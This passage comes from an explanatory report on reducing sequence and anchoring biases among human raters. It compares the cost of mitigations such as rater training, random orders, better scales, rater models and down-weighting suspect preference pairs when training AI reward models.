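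A developer could adapt the method by lowering β for choices made just after an exceptionally good or bad pair of answers. The developer would need only a record of the order in which the rater saw the pairs, and wouldn't need to know the direction of the bias. The gain might be small, because lowering β would discard information and comparisons already cancel any contrast that affects both answers equally.

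### What each method costs

| Method | Who has to act, and how often | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Training with practice and feedback | Trainers and every rater, for several hours | Correct scores for the practice items |
| Separate random orders | Whoever sets up the rating software, once | Nothing about the bias |
| More categories and described points | Whoever designs the scale, once for each task | What each level of quality looks like |
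| Example items | A panel for each task, and every rater before or during each session | Correct scores for the examples |
| Hiding other scores | Whoever designs the rating form, once | Which scores could act as anchors |
| Rater model with severity only | An analyst, for each batch | Which raters scored the same items |
| Rater model with the previous item | An analyst, for each batch | The same, plus the order in which each rater saw the items |
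| Less weight for suspect choices | A developer, each time they train a reward model | Which choices are likely to be biased |

Training can take a lot of time even when it works. Edwards and colleagues cite a programme for medical assessors by Kogan and colleagues that raised accuracy from 49.7% to 58.1%, but took six hours and three further sessions over three months. That time may be worthwhile for a testing company that employs the same markers for years. But as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out, AI developers often hire raters through crowdsourcing sites or for temporary projects, so they would have to keep training new people. A random order or a better scale works for every new rater without further effort.

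These cheaper methods are weakest where one person's judgement decides the outcome. A lone examiner's errors cannot average out, and nobody else has scored the same candidates, so a rater model has no other scores to compare with the examiner's. The organisation can still hide other people's scores and describe each point on the scale, but beyond that it has to train the examiner or pay for another one.
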